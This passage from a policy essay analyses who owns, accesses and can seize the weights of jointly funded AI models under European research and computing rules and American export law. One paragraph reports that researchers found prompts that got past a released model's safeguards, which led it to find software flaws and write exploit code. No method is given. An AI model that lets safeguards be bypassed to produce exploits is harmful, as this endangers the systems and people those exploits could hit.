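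These terms may not last, because the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) is a redraft of the rules for a successor programme planned for 2028 to 2034.

| | Who owns the results | Who may use them, and on what terms | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | CERN owns technology that contractors make for it; scientific results are public | Anyone may use published results; companies can license CERN's technology, in some cases free | CERN may do no military work, but cannot control the use of what it publishes |
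| ITER | The member, company or ITER Organization that made them | Members: free for public fusion research, commercial terms for fusion business, by negotiation for anything else | Members may use project technology only for peaceful purposes |
| ESA (fully paid work) | Usually the contractor | Participating states: free for ESA programmes, reduced price for their own public space needs, market price otherwise | Exclusively peaceful purposes, which many governments read as non-aggressive |
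| Horizon Europe | The beneficiary that generated them | Project partners: free for project work, fair and reasonable terms for exploitation; governments: very limited rights | Funded work must be civil, with an exception for some single companies; no general ban on later military use |

### What B would get for its 30 per cent

In the running example, B pays 30 per cent of the cost, and its laboratory retrains the joint model on machines in A. Suppose the four states replace their own contract with each body's rules in turn, reading "AI" wherever the rules refer to fusion or space.

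Under CERN's rules, the joint body would become an international laboratory with its own immunities and would own the weights. B would have one vote in four, the same as D. If the laboratory treated the model as a scientific result, B would receive the weights on the same day as everyone else, including countries that had paid nothing. If it treated the model as technology, B would have to ask for a licence, which the treaty does not guarantee. B's defence ministry could not commission work from the laboratory, but it could run the weights if they were published.

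ITER's rules would give B a firm right to use the model in research. It would hardly matter whether the joint body or A's operating company owned the file, because both would owe B the same free and irrevocable licence for public AI research. B's companies could build products on the model on terms as good as anyone's, and B would keep its licences if it left. D would have the same rights for a third of the price. The rules do not clearly cover everyday government work, such as B's tax office using the model to read tax returns, which is neither research nor obviously commerce. ITER's drafters had no need to provide for such work because governments would not use an experimental reactor for it.

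Under ESA's rules, A's operating company would own the model it trained. B's tax office would be better off than under ITER's rules, because a participating state pays a reduced price for its own public needs. B's companies would pay the market price, and the operating company might be able to refuse one that competed with it. Unlike the other rules, ESA's Convention requires the agency to involve each member's industry, taking into account what that member pays, so B could expect a substantial part of the work and some of the know-how that stays with the people who do it. B's laboratory would own whatever it developed under its own contract.

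Horizon Europe's rules would give B's laboratory substantial rights but its government almost none. As a beneficiary, the laboratory would own the retrained model jointly with the operating company if their contributions could not be separated. It could then license the model to B's ministries and companies, after giving notice and paying fair compensation. A state that contributed money but had no organisation in the project could not get access this way. The funder's right to object to a transfer to B would apply if B were, for example, an Asian state outside the programme, but not if it were the United Kingdom, which has been associated with the programme since 2024.

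Which rules are best for B therefore depends on who in B wants the model. ITER's rules would suit its researchers and ESA's would suit its ministries, while its laboratory might prefer Horizon Europe's.

### One file instead of many inventions

Arguments for copying CERN in AI have mostly been about money and organisation. Hoos and Irgens, who lead a European confederation of AI laboratories, list six reasons for CERN's success, including its treaty, its stable public funding and its independence from industry. None of the six concerns ownership of results. That omission is reasonable for a laboratory that publishes its results, but a consortium that wants to keep its weights secret would have to settle who owns them.

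The existing rules suit model weights in one respect, because they do not depend on weights being property. Horizon Europe defines results to include data, know-how and information "whether or not it can be protected". ESA has a category for knowledge that no formal right covers, and ITER counts documented trade secrets as intellectual property. Doubts about whether copyright protects weights therefore matter less among the partners, who would owe each other access under their agreement anyway.

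The rules are less well suited to handing over model weights. A patent licence is useful on its own because anyone can read the patent, but permission to use secret weights is useless without a copy or hosted access. ITER's annex includes a general duty to give other members access to intellectual property, but it doesn't specify what the owner must deliver. ESA's duty to supply documents and know-how comes closer to doing so. A consortium would need to name the files, including the checkpoints, and the date by which each partner must receive them.

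Background is a more serious problem. Engineers can usually identify a contractor's older component in a satellite and, at some cost, replace it. But if A's operating company brings a base model to the project and the partners train it further, as the Apertus team did with its own earlier model, the training changes the original weights throughout the model, and nobody can then remove the company's contribution. Under ITER's rules, the base model would be confidential background, so B would be entitled only to best efforts to provide access, at a commercial price. The company could plausibly argue that B cannot have the joint model without the base model, and that B's free licence does not cover the base model. Horizon Europe's requirement to declare restrictions before signing would at least warn B in time. Requiring partners to contribute any base model on the same terms as the results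 would be safer.

The limits on transfers are also aimed at assets unlike model weights. The EU's right to object covers sales and exclusive licences because a company that builds a factory around a patent usually wants to keep competitors out. But a foreign company can run a model with a non-exclusive licence and a copy of the weights. The right to object does not cover non-exclusive licences or publication, although other beneficiaries can object to publication that would significantly harm their legitimate interests.

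ITER lets each member pass its research licence on to institutions in its territory. This is fairly safe for reactor technology, because someone who steals the design of one magnet is still a long way from having a reactor. Sharing model weights this way would be riskier, because the weights file is most of what the AI project is worth and every institute that holds a copy is another place to steal it from. An essay on a "CERN for AI" from Chatham House, a London think tank, raises a related concern about commercial models. Researchers at a central institution might need to copy a company's model to test it, which could spread the model before anyone had tested it adequately.

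### Can licences limited by purpose still work?

There is a good reply to much of this. Patented methods and engineering drawings are also information that people could always copy. ITER and ESA manage them by separating ownership from use and setting different terms for different uses, a method that isn't limited to machines. The four states could allow free use for research and public services, offer commercial licences on ITER's equal-treatment terms, and forbid use for weapons work.

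The reply is strongest for hosted access, because the operator can check at least some of what B's agencies do with the model. ITER's rule for confidential background resembles this arrangement, since it lets the owner supply a finished item and keep the secret inside it. The valuable part of that rule for B is the promise of terms as good as those the owner gives its other customers. B could rely on the rule for essential public services only if it imposed a stronger duty than best efforts and guaranteed continued service.

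Limits on how B may use the model are harder to enforce once B has its own copy, and how much harder depends on the use. If a company in B sold a service built on the joint model without a licence, the others would probably find out, because the company would have to advertise. If B's defence ministry ran the model on its own computers, the others might never know, because the ministry would need only the model file and some chips. ITER's peaceful-use clause also depends on trust, but other governments have some chance of noticing a violation, because turning reactor technology into a weapon would take special materials and facilities.

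A military purpose is also difficult to define for a general model. Guidance on the EU's new funding, *Dual-use and defence technologies*, treats a product as dual-use only if it has a credible market among both civilian and military customers. A model that writes software and summarises documents would probably pass that test as soon as it was finished, whatever its makers intended. A ban on "military use" might or might not cover running an army's payroll. The partners would do better to list the activities they want to exclude, such as choosing targets or designing weapons, and to state whether defence ministries may have accounts.

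The partners also need a remedy that works against a state. Under ITER's rules a dispute may end in mediation, and an irrevocable licence leaves the others with little to withdraw. Horizon Europe's rule that a defaulting partner can lose its access rights is more promising, but only if the others can actually cut off access. If the partner has its own copy, they could withhold updates and the next model. That would matter to B if it expected the next model to be much better, but less so if its existing copy was good enough for the forbidden use.

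## Does paying for a shared computer give a state rights over models trained on it?

ITER, ESA and Horizon Europe set terms for results because their funders pay for research. Europe's joint computing programmes mostly pay for machines and share out time on them. A contributing state gets hours for its own researchers, agencies and companies to run their programs, but it generally gets no claim on models that others train in the remaining hours.

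### Owners, operators and users

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers with money from the EU and participating states, some of which are outside the EU. Under its 2021 founding regulation, it owns some machines outright and others jointly. Every machine must be in an EU member state, where a "hosting entity", usually a national computing centre, operates it.

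The owner, operator and user of a EuroHPC supercomputer are normally different parties. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)569* defines access time as computing time that users receive "to execute their computer programmes". The definition does not cover what the programs produce. The agreement with each hosting entity must provide for protecting trade secrets, and an unpublished weights file is usually a trade secret.

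A group that trains a model on a shared computer keeps whatever rights the law gives it, unless its members have agreed otherwise or another funder has attached conditions. A Horizon Europe grant would not change much, because its beneficiaries also own their results. Researchers who get free computing time normally have to report how they used it and acknowledge the machine in their publications, but neither duty gives the states that paid for the machine a copy of the weights.

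EuroLLM-9B, a model with nine billion weights, was released in December 2024. Universities and companies in Portugal, the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands built it to handle all the official EU languages and eleven others. They trained it on MareNostrum 5, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Barcelona. The Joint Undertaking owned the machine, a Spanish centre operated it, and Spain, Portugal and Turkey had helped to pay for it, but none of them gained ownership of the model as a result.

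The developers released the weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Anyone may copy, alter or sell the model without paying, provided they keep the legal notices, and the developers cannot withdraw permission from anyone who complies. Turkey, which helped pay for the computer but had no organisation in the team, has the same rights under the licence as Portugal, which had several. Brazil, which paid for neither the computer nor the team, has them too. The developers still own any copyright that exists in the weights, but they have given everyone else most of the rights an owner would have.

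Spain's position would be quite different if a start-up had trained the model. Small companies can also use EuroHPC machines for private innovation. If a company trained a model in Barcelona and kept the weights secret, a Spanish ministry that wanted to use the model would presumably have to pay the company for access.

### What the public buys in a gigafactory

The EU's planned "AI gigafactories" are mainly private and much larger than its existing supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) estimate the cost of each site at €4–5 billion or more and describe the public role as that of a "strategic anchor customer". A consortium of companies and other partners pays to build and run the site, and public authorities commit in advance to buying some of its computing time.

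The legal basis is a January 2026 amendment to the EuroHPC regulation, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026). It allows two forms of EU support. The EU can pay up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, in which case the Joint Undertaking owns the corresponding part of the hardware for at least five years. Or the EU can agree in advance to buy access time worth up to the same amount, without owning any hardware. Under either option, one or more participating states must at least match the EU's contribution.

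Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the call for tenders uses the second option. The EU pays in instalments over five years, starting when the site is ready. Owning chips under the first option would have given the EU some say over the machines, but no right to a model that a customer trained on them. If the consortium had then taken over the Joint Undertaking's hardware, the EU would have received the remaining value as more access time.

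Access time is proportional to payment. The larger gigafactories must start with at least 40,000 chips, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents, and the EU is to contribute €200 million to each in this first phase. In EuroHPC JU's example, two states match this with €120 million and €80 million. Suppose that €200 million is exactly 17 per cent of the hardware's cost, making the total about €1.18 billion, and that each payer's share of the machine equals its share of the cost.

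| Payer | Payment | Share of hardware cost | Chips available on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | €200 million | 17% | 6,800 |
| First state | €120 million | 10.2% | 4,080 |
| Second state | €80 million | 6.8% | 2,720 |
| Consortium, for its own customers | The rest | 66% | 26,400 |

The public shares would probably be somewhat smaller in practice, because the price of an hour has to cover electricity and staff as well as chips. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (note, November 2025) explains that the formula accounts for these operating costs to avoid burdening the consortia further.

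Even the second state's share is a lot of computing power. Training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model took about 1.4 million chip-hours, which 2,720 similar chips could supply in three weeks. The second state could train a model of that size on its own, own it to the extent that anyone can own a model, and refuse to show it to the first state.

States that divide the hours by payment never need to agree about weights, but their separate training runs are smaller than a joint one could be. If the EU and the two states wanted the best model their money could buy, they would do better to combine their 13,600 chips in one run. They would then have a joint model, and they would need a separate agreement on who owned it, who held the file and who could release it, because their shares of computing time would not settle those questions.

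A large training run also depends on the operator's cooperation. The EU's 17 per cent share equals 62 days a year on the whole machine, but the consortium has other customers to serve. For exceptionally heavy work such as training a large model, the consortium is only required to provide the computing power in a single block "on a best-efforts basis and to the extent possible". A government that planned to train a frontier model with its share could buy enough hours but be unable to use them all at once.

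### Much of the purchase is use of existing models

The public buyers will receive only part of their time as raw computing power. EuroHPC JU divides the services into three layers. The first gives expert users direct access to the chips, and the second adds managed tools for building and training models. The third offers ready-made models, either open-source or commercial, that the gigafactory already hosts. This layer is meant particularly for public administrations and small companies without their own AI specialists.

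The third layer, hosted access to models, will initially make up half of the time that public buyers purchase from medium-sized gigafactories and 40 per cent of the time they purchase from large ones. The buyers can depart from this mix by up to 10 per cent in the first contract and more freely later. Some of the hosted models may belong to companies, and a tax office that uses one has no more right to its weights than any other subscriber. The office's requests would at least run on machines in the EU, which may be most of what it wants.

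According to the tender, companies and public bodies will need certainty to move their most sensitive work to a gigafactory. Whether they bring models or train them there, they must know that their "proprietary AI models remain under their exclusive control and governance". A general right for the funding states to copy or use models trained there would remove that certainty. It would also be hard to reconcile with the finances, because the public buyers cover only about a third of the hardware's cost if they pay 17 per cent each, and the consortium has to attract customers to cover the rest.

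The funding states get some control over the site. Each gigafactory must have a public governance body made up of the European Commission and the participating states that pay for it. Under the Council of the European Union's amendment, this body must approve in advance any major change of ownership or strategic purpose, and any plan to move critical assets out of the EU. Decisions concerning the body need at least 75 per cent of the votes on the Joint Undertaking's board, where the states' votes depend on how much each has committed to that gigafactory. These powers are useful for controlling the site, but a customer's model belongs to the customer, so the body probably could not use them to stop a company from taking its own weights to another continent.

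No gigafactory has yet won a contract. CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, reports that eighteen member states have signed the joint purchasing agreement. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), the programme could bring in up to €10 billion of public money and another €20 billion of private investment. Of the EU's €5 billion share, €1 billion is for the first phase and the rest depends on the next long-term EU budget.

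The original deadline for bids was 12 November 2026. An update to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended it to 4 February 2027 for the four medium-sized sites, so that governments could finish their budget procedures. Bidding for the three large sites closed on 3 December 2026. The winners will have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to start operating, so states still have time to decide what they want from models trained with their computing hours.

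### When free time comes with a duty to share

The amended regulation makes one important exception to the pattern of selling computer time without controlling the results. The EU may give free access time to European projects that develop "open-frontier AI models", and member states can add time of their own. The Joint Undertaking is to choose the projects through an open competition. The models must "be made widely available to public authorities across Europe" as well as to European scientists and businesses.

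This is the closest that EuroHPC comes to giving its funders a right in a model, but every member state gets the same benefit, including those that contributed nothing to the gigafactory. A French start-up that had no part in the training benefits too. The developer presumably keeps ownership.

The meaning of "widely available" is less certain. The word "open" suggests that the weights should be published, but the amendment does not define an open-frontier model. A developer could argue that running the model as a free service for European users is enough. That would suit a town council that wanted to summarise documents, but a government that feared losing access would still be at risk because the developer would hold the only copy. If the aim is independence, the competition rules should require the winner to deliver the weights, preferably with the base model and the code needed to run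 it.

The duty of openness could also prove too strong. A project might win free computing time by promising openness, then find that its model could seriously help someone design a weapon. The regulation has no explicit exception for such a case. The Joint Undertaking should set one out, and name who decides when it applies, before it awards the time, because a project that has already announced its release date will be under pressure to keep to it.

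Conditions of this kind seem to be the most practical way for states to get rights from a shared computer. A public body that gives away computing hours can reasonably ask for something in return, and developers who dislike the terms can buy hours elsewhere. It would be much harder to justify the same condition for a company that paid full price. The regulation already lets others use the computer for free, including small companies working on private innovation, without requiring them to share their models. Governments could ask those users for something less than publication, such as a licence for public agencies, so they can keep their trade secrets.

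### Foreign users and members from outside the EU

Gigafactories may take customers from anywhere, subject to screening. If an access agreement with an organisation from a non-EU country might raise concerns about the EU's security, autonomy or strategic interests, the public governance body must approve it first. The screening covers the whole site, including capacity that a large customer rents and resells to its own users. The company that leads the consortium must be under European control.

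Large customers are exempt from some of the other safeguards. Global cloud companies can act as anchor customers, committing early to rent a large part of the site. They may run their part with considerable autonomy, and the services they sell from it may fall outside the general sovereignty conditions. Open Future sees a contradiction, since the firms most able to make such a site profitable probably include the American companies Europe wants to depend on less.

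The criticism is fair, but how much it matters for control of models depends on who uses the rented part. If an American company trains its own model there, the EU loses some capacity, but its claim to the model is no weaker than if the company had trained it in Texas. The risk is greater for a European customer that trains its model through the American company's service, because a company answerable to another government may then have practical control of the file, even though the file is in Europe. A European agency that uses a gigafactory for the sake of sovereignty should therefore ask who operates its part of the site.

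The free part of the EU's computing time has narrower rules. Users must live, be established or be located in a member state or in a country associated with Horizon Europe or one of two other EU funding programmes. Within that group, time is free for public bodies, for industrial users' work on certain EU-funded research, and for private innovation by small and growing companies. Eligibility for this time depends mainly on location, whereas eligibility to join a consortium also depends on who controls a company.

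A non-EU country can obtain better terms by signing an "AI gigafactory Cooperation Agreement" with the Joint Undertaking. The Council of the European Union defines this as an agreement that settles whether companies controlled from that country can join a consortium and use the machines. Once a country has signed one, the usual restrictions on its companies joining a consortium do not in principle apply. These agreements govern access, so a Japanese laboratory admitted under one would own its models on the same basis as a German laboratory.

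A non-EU country can also become a full member of EuroHPC if it is associated with Horizon Europe or with the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital infrastructure. Canada, which has been associated with Horizon Europe since 2024, joined EuroHPC in October 2026. Because of its association with Horizon Europe, the gigafactory rules allow Canada's researchers and small companies to use the EU's free computing time. As a participating state, Canada can also commit its own money and receive computing time in proportion.

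Even as a member, Canada has fewer rights than EU countries. It cannot host a gigafactory, because each one must be in an EU member state. Only the EU and its member states can vote when the board selects gigafactories or sets the conditions for the EU's access time, though Canada would have votes on the governance of a gigafactory it helped pay for. Canada can train a model in Europe and keep the rights to it, but the only machines available are subject to other states' laws, so it would be wise to bring a copy of the weights home as soon as training ends.

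### The European Future AI Initiative

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) goes further than the gigafactories because its governments are founding a research laboratory. According to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. They plan to combine public computing capacity with private investment.

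Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes the laboratory as non-profit and reports private commitments of €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion, with work expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a machine-written summary of a French news report, says the laboratory will be open, will study new designs such as models of the physical world, and will have 100 million chip-hours a year. The chip-hours figure needs confirmation from a better source.

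If the figure of 100 million chip-hours a year is roughly correct, the public contribution is substantial. It is equal to about 11,400 chips running constantly, enough for about 70 training runs the size of Olmo 3's. At the $2 an hour that Olmo 3's developers assumed, it would be worth $200 million a year. The private commitments average €160 million a year. Governments would then be supplying about half the laboratory's resources, which would put them in a good position to negotiate rights in the results.

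Paying for a shared computer does not automatically give a state rights over models trained on it, so states will need to negotiate those rights. They do not get them just because a laboratory is "non-profit" or "open". A non-profit body cannot pay its surplus to its backers, but it can normally own patents, sell licences and keep files secret. OpenAI was still a non-profit in February 2019 when it declined to publish the full weights of its GPT-2 model, citing the risk of misuse. It released them nine months later. An open laboratory may publish its papers and code but keep its weights private.

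EFAI's research subject also affects which rights are worth having. If the laboratory is looking for new designs, its most valuable product may be a method that makes models cheaper or more capable, and the weights of its test models may soon be out of date. An agreement that covered only weights would not cover that method. Publishing the method would make it available to everyone, but organisations with large computing clusters and experienced engineers would be best placed to use it. The private backers could gain a lead this way without any special legal privilege, particularly if their staff worked in the laboratory and saw results early.

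For the seven states, the important terms are who owns the models and patents, whether private partners get early or exclusive access, and who can delay or refuse a release. A sensible minimum would be a permanent licence for every founding state to use all the results for public purposes, similar to the research licence that ITER's members get, and a duty on the laboratory to deliver the files. Private partners could still have commercial rights. In return for €800 million, they might reasonably ask for a few months' head start on products, but an exclusive licence would leave governments paying for models they had helped to create.

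The computing time may come with its own conditions, depending on its source. If EFAI won some of its hours in the competition for open-frontier models, it would have to make the resulting models widely available in Europe. If the seven governments gave the hours from their national shares, they could set any terms they agreed on. According to EuroHPC JU's answers to questions about the programme, each state manages its own share of a gigafactory, so one state could in principle attach a condition that the other six did not want. It would be better for all seven to agree on a common condition before the laboratory trains its first large model, since a state that has already handed over its hours has much less to bargain with.

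### A common base with national versions

Project Tapestry is an initiative of the AI Alliance, an association of companies, universities and research institutes that IBM and Meta launched in 2023. Its partners plan to train a base model together, and each will then keep control of its own national version. EuroHPC's members, by contrast, share a computer and may never have a model in common.

This division makes sense because the partners pay for the expensive base training only once. Each then adapts the base to its own language, laws and public services, which is where governments are most likely to disagree. In the four-state example, B could train its version of the shared base to answer questions about its tax code, and D could make its version more cautious about medical advice, without either needing the other's permission.

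As with any joint model, D is independent only if it holds the files, here both the base weights and its own version. If it then left the project, it would lose only the next base model, though that may be a considerable loss if the old one becomes outdated quickly.

Even if each state controls its own version, the partners still share some problems in the base model. If the base has memorised copyrighted songs, every version probably contains them. If the base leaked, people could use it without the limits the partners had trained into their own versions. The partners therefore still need joint rules for the base model's training data, storage and release.

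## Which governments can seize, restrict or block the weights?

A contract or licence binds the parties that accept it, but a government can override it. Whether or not it helped pay for the model, a government can exert control over the weights through the territory where the machines are located, through companies and people subject to its law, or through the chips and software its industry supplied.

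### The host state's police, courts and emergency powers

The host state's police can enter the building where the weights are stored if they have a warrant, and prosecutors can take the disks as evidence or copy them. A civil court can order the operator to delete a file or stop using it, an order that a songwriter might seek after the Munich rulings. Legislators wrote most of these powers without AI in mind, but the powers cover any computer file.

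Governments can use emergency powers without a crime or a lawsuit. Under the French defence code, as amended in 2023, the government can requisition any goods and services it needs to counter a threat to activities essential to the nation. In March 2020, France used a similar power to requisition protective masks, including a stock that the Swedish company Mölnlycke kept in Lyon, part of which was meant for Italy and Spain. France relented only after weeks of pressure from Sweden. All four countries belonged to the EU, whose treaties guarantee the free movement of goods with exceptions for public health.

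If A's defence ministry ordered the operating company to copy the joint model, the other partners might never find out, whereas they would notice the loss of masks.

A host government can also take control of a company without taking its property. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself power to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, because it feared the owner was moving technology out of Europe. China then halted exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. A could direct the operating company in much the same way. Whether B, C and D could make A stop would depend on what they could withhold in return.

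### Orders to companies and their staff

A government can order a company to produce files the company stores abroad. The best-known law of this kind is the American CLOUD Act of 2018. Congress passed it while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to hand over emails stored in Ireland. The Act requires communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to produce customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it.

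If the four states kept their model with an American cloud company, the file would probably count as customer data even if the disks were in A. But investigators generally need a warrant to get the contents of a customer's files, which means persuading a judge that the files probably contain evidence of a crime. The Act doesn't allow the United States to take a model merely because it is useful, or to shut it down. It also doesn't require a company to decrypt a file when only the customer has the key, but a model normally has to be unencrypted on the machine that runs it.

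A company can ask an American court to cancel a demand for data that conflicts with foreign law. The CLOUD Act's own procedure for this covers only countries that have signed an agreement with the United States under the Act, such as the United Kingdom and Australia. In June 2025, Microsoft's head of legal affairs in France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without French consent. He added that this had never happened.

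Some laws also depend on the nationality of the people who handle a technology. In American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States can be a "deemed export" to that person's country. A joint project is very exposed to such rules because its partners will want their own engineers on the site. If A had such a rule, it could keep engineers from B and C away from the weights even if the weights stayed where they were.

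### What the United States ordered in June 2026

The most important test so far of a government's power over a model involved a private company, Anthropic, which released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

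Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter.

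Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. "Foreign person" meant anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, and any organisation not incorporated in the United States. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the department also threatened prosecution. The letter did not order Anthropic to switch the models off, but the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

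The stated reason was a risk that the models would be diverted to foreign military intelligence, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, published in iTnews. Anthropic disputed the danger. It later found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. But the order took effect as soon as it arrived, and the letter Anthropic received gave no technical details. An operating company in A would probably also comply first and contest the order afterwards.

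| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Fable 5: the public; Mythos 5: selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires licences for all foreign persons | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts named "trusted partners" for Mythos 5 | Fable 5: no customers; Mythos 5: a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | No immediate change |
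| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | Fable 5: the public worldwide; Mythos 5: still only approved US organisations |

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the exemption of 26 June also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all the approved organisations were American. So a Canadian engineer at an approved company could use Mythos 5 even though the Canadian government could not.

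### Which European users lost access?

European customers of Fable 5 lost a working service, as did everyone else. Public accounts are less clear about ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write in *Access is Not Safety* that Europe received Mythos 5 on 2 June and lost it ten days later. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) likewise lists ENISA and NATO among the bodies the order cut off.

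This seems to be wrong for ENISA. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported in early June that Anthropic had offered access, but that the EU still had to set up security arrangements and an ENISA official had confirmed the agency did not yet have access. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, ENISA did not begin testing Mythos 5 until about three months later. So when the agency lost the offer in June, it was not yet using the tool.

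Most of the delay came after the United States had lifted the order. Techzine attributes the delay partly to long negotiations over the scope of ENISA's access. When the agency began, a newer version, Mythos 5.1, already existed, and ENISA did not have it. A state that depends on hosted access can therefore fall behind even when no government is blocking that access.

Britain is a US ally, but when its government asked the White House for an exemption from the cut-off, The Next Web reports that the answer was "zero chance".

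### Is giving someone access to a model an export?

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let Commerce tell a particular company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

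Commerce often uses such "is-informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. It can send them privately and without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the breadth of this letter was unprecedented. The regulation on military intelligence names specific countries, but the letter covered every foreign person.

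The other weakness is that remote use of a model may not count as an "export". In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce treated remote use of software in the cloud as outside export control, provided that the user did not receive the technology or source code. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires the "release" of a technology, and that someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights.

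Commerce could respond that, through distillation, a rival can train a copy of a model on its replies. The Harvard essay compares this to software. Engineers can, with effort, work back from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs. It is therefore hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answer a controlled release.

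Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests another argument for the government, which is that some outputs might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they gave a user the information needed to build a cyberweapon. This argument would justify controls on dangerous answers much better than controls on every answer. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to rule.

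These doubts are much smaller for the weights themselves. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits weights most clearly, because they are the technology, and according to the Harvard essay, access to them is probably a release. This is a problem for D if A has similar laws. A's lawyers might struggle to describe withdrawing hosted access as an export control, but sending D its own copy of the weights is plainly an export that A could forbid.

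Once D has the file, A can still prohibit D from passing it on, but cannot retrieve it. An open-weight release would end most of A's legal power over the file, along with everyone else's, because American export regulations generally do not cover technology that anyone can freely obtain.

### Rules that follow American chips

The United States also applies its export rules to some goods made entirely abroad. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, a foreign item can need an American licence if it is made from certain American technology, or in a plant whose major components are made from such technology. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a penalty of about $36 million against the German company Bosch in June 2026. Two subsidiaries had made sensors and automotive software in Germany with equipment derived from American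 technology, and Bosch knew that the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users.

A data centre full of American-designed chips is rather like such a plant, with model weights as its product. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration applied this idea in its AI Diffusion Rule, the first American rule to control exports of model weights. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, the rule required licences for unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It could also cover weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology or equipment. Open-weight models were exempt.

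Europe's public models were well below this threshold. A common estimate is that training takes six calculations per weight per token. For the original 70-billion-weight Apertus model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, that gives 6.3 × 10^24 calculations, about a sixteenth of the threshold. A gigafactory could reach the threshold in roughly ten weeks with 40,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, which would together perform about 1.6 × 10^19 calculations a second.

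The rule barred the transfer of weights above the threshold to China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that elsewhere, only companies based in a favoured group of countries could store them, in data centres that met strict security standards. The group, made up of the United States and 18 allies, included Germany, France, Italy, Finland and the Netherlands but not Poland or Luxembourg, so it would have divided the seven founders of EFAI. A joint laboratory could have found it harder to send a large model to Warsaw than to Berlin.

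Renting machines in the United States would not have avoided the rule. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* describes a warning to American cloud companies about training an advanced model for a foreign organisation's US subsidiary and then handing over the weights. A consortium that set up an American company to rent chips would have fitted that description.

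The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Companies would have had to comply with most of it two days later. Miller & Chevalier found that the text was still formally in the regulations in mid-2026, with removal planned by the end of September. The rule never became a working system, but a later government could reuse its method.

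### What governs weights now?

The United States does not currently enforce a general rule requiring a licence to send unpublished weights to an ally. Its older controls on particular countries, military uses and sanctioned organisations still apply. Commerce can also impose a requirement on a named company by letter, as it did in June. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that when Commerce lifted those controls, it reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Those commitments include working with the government on the release of future models.

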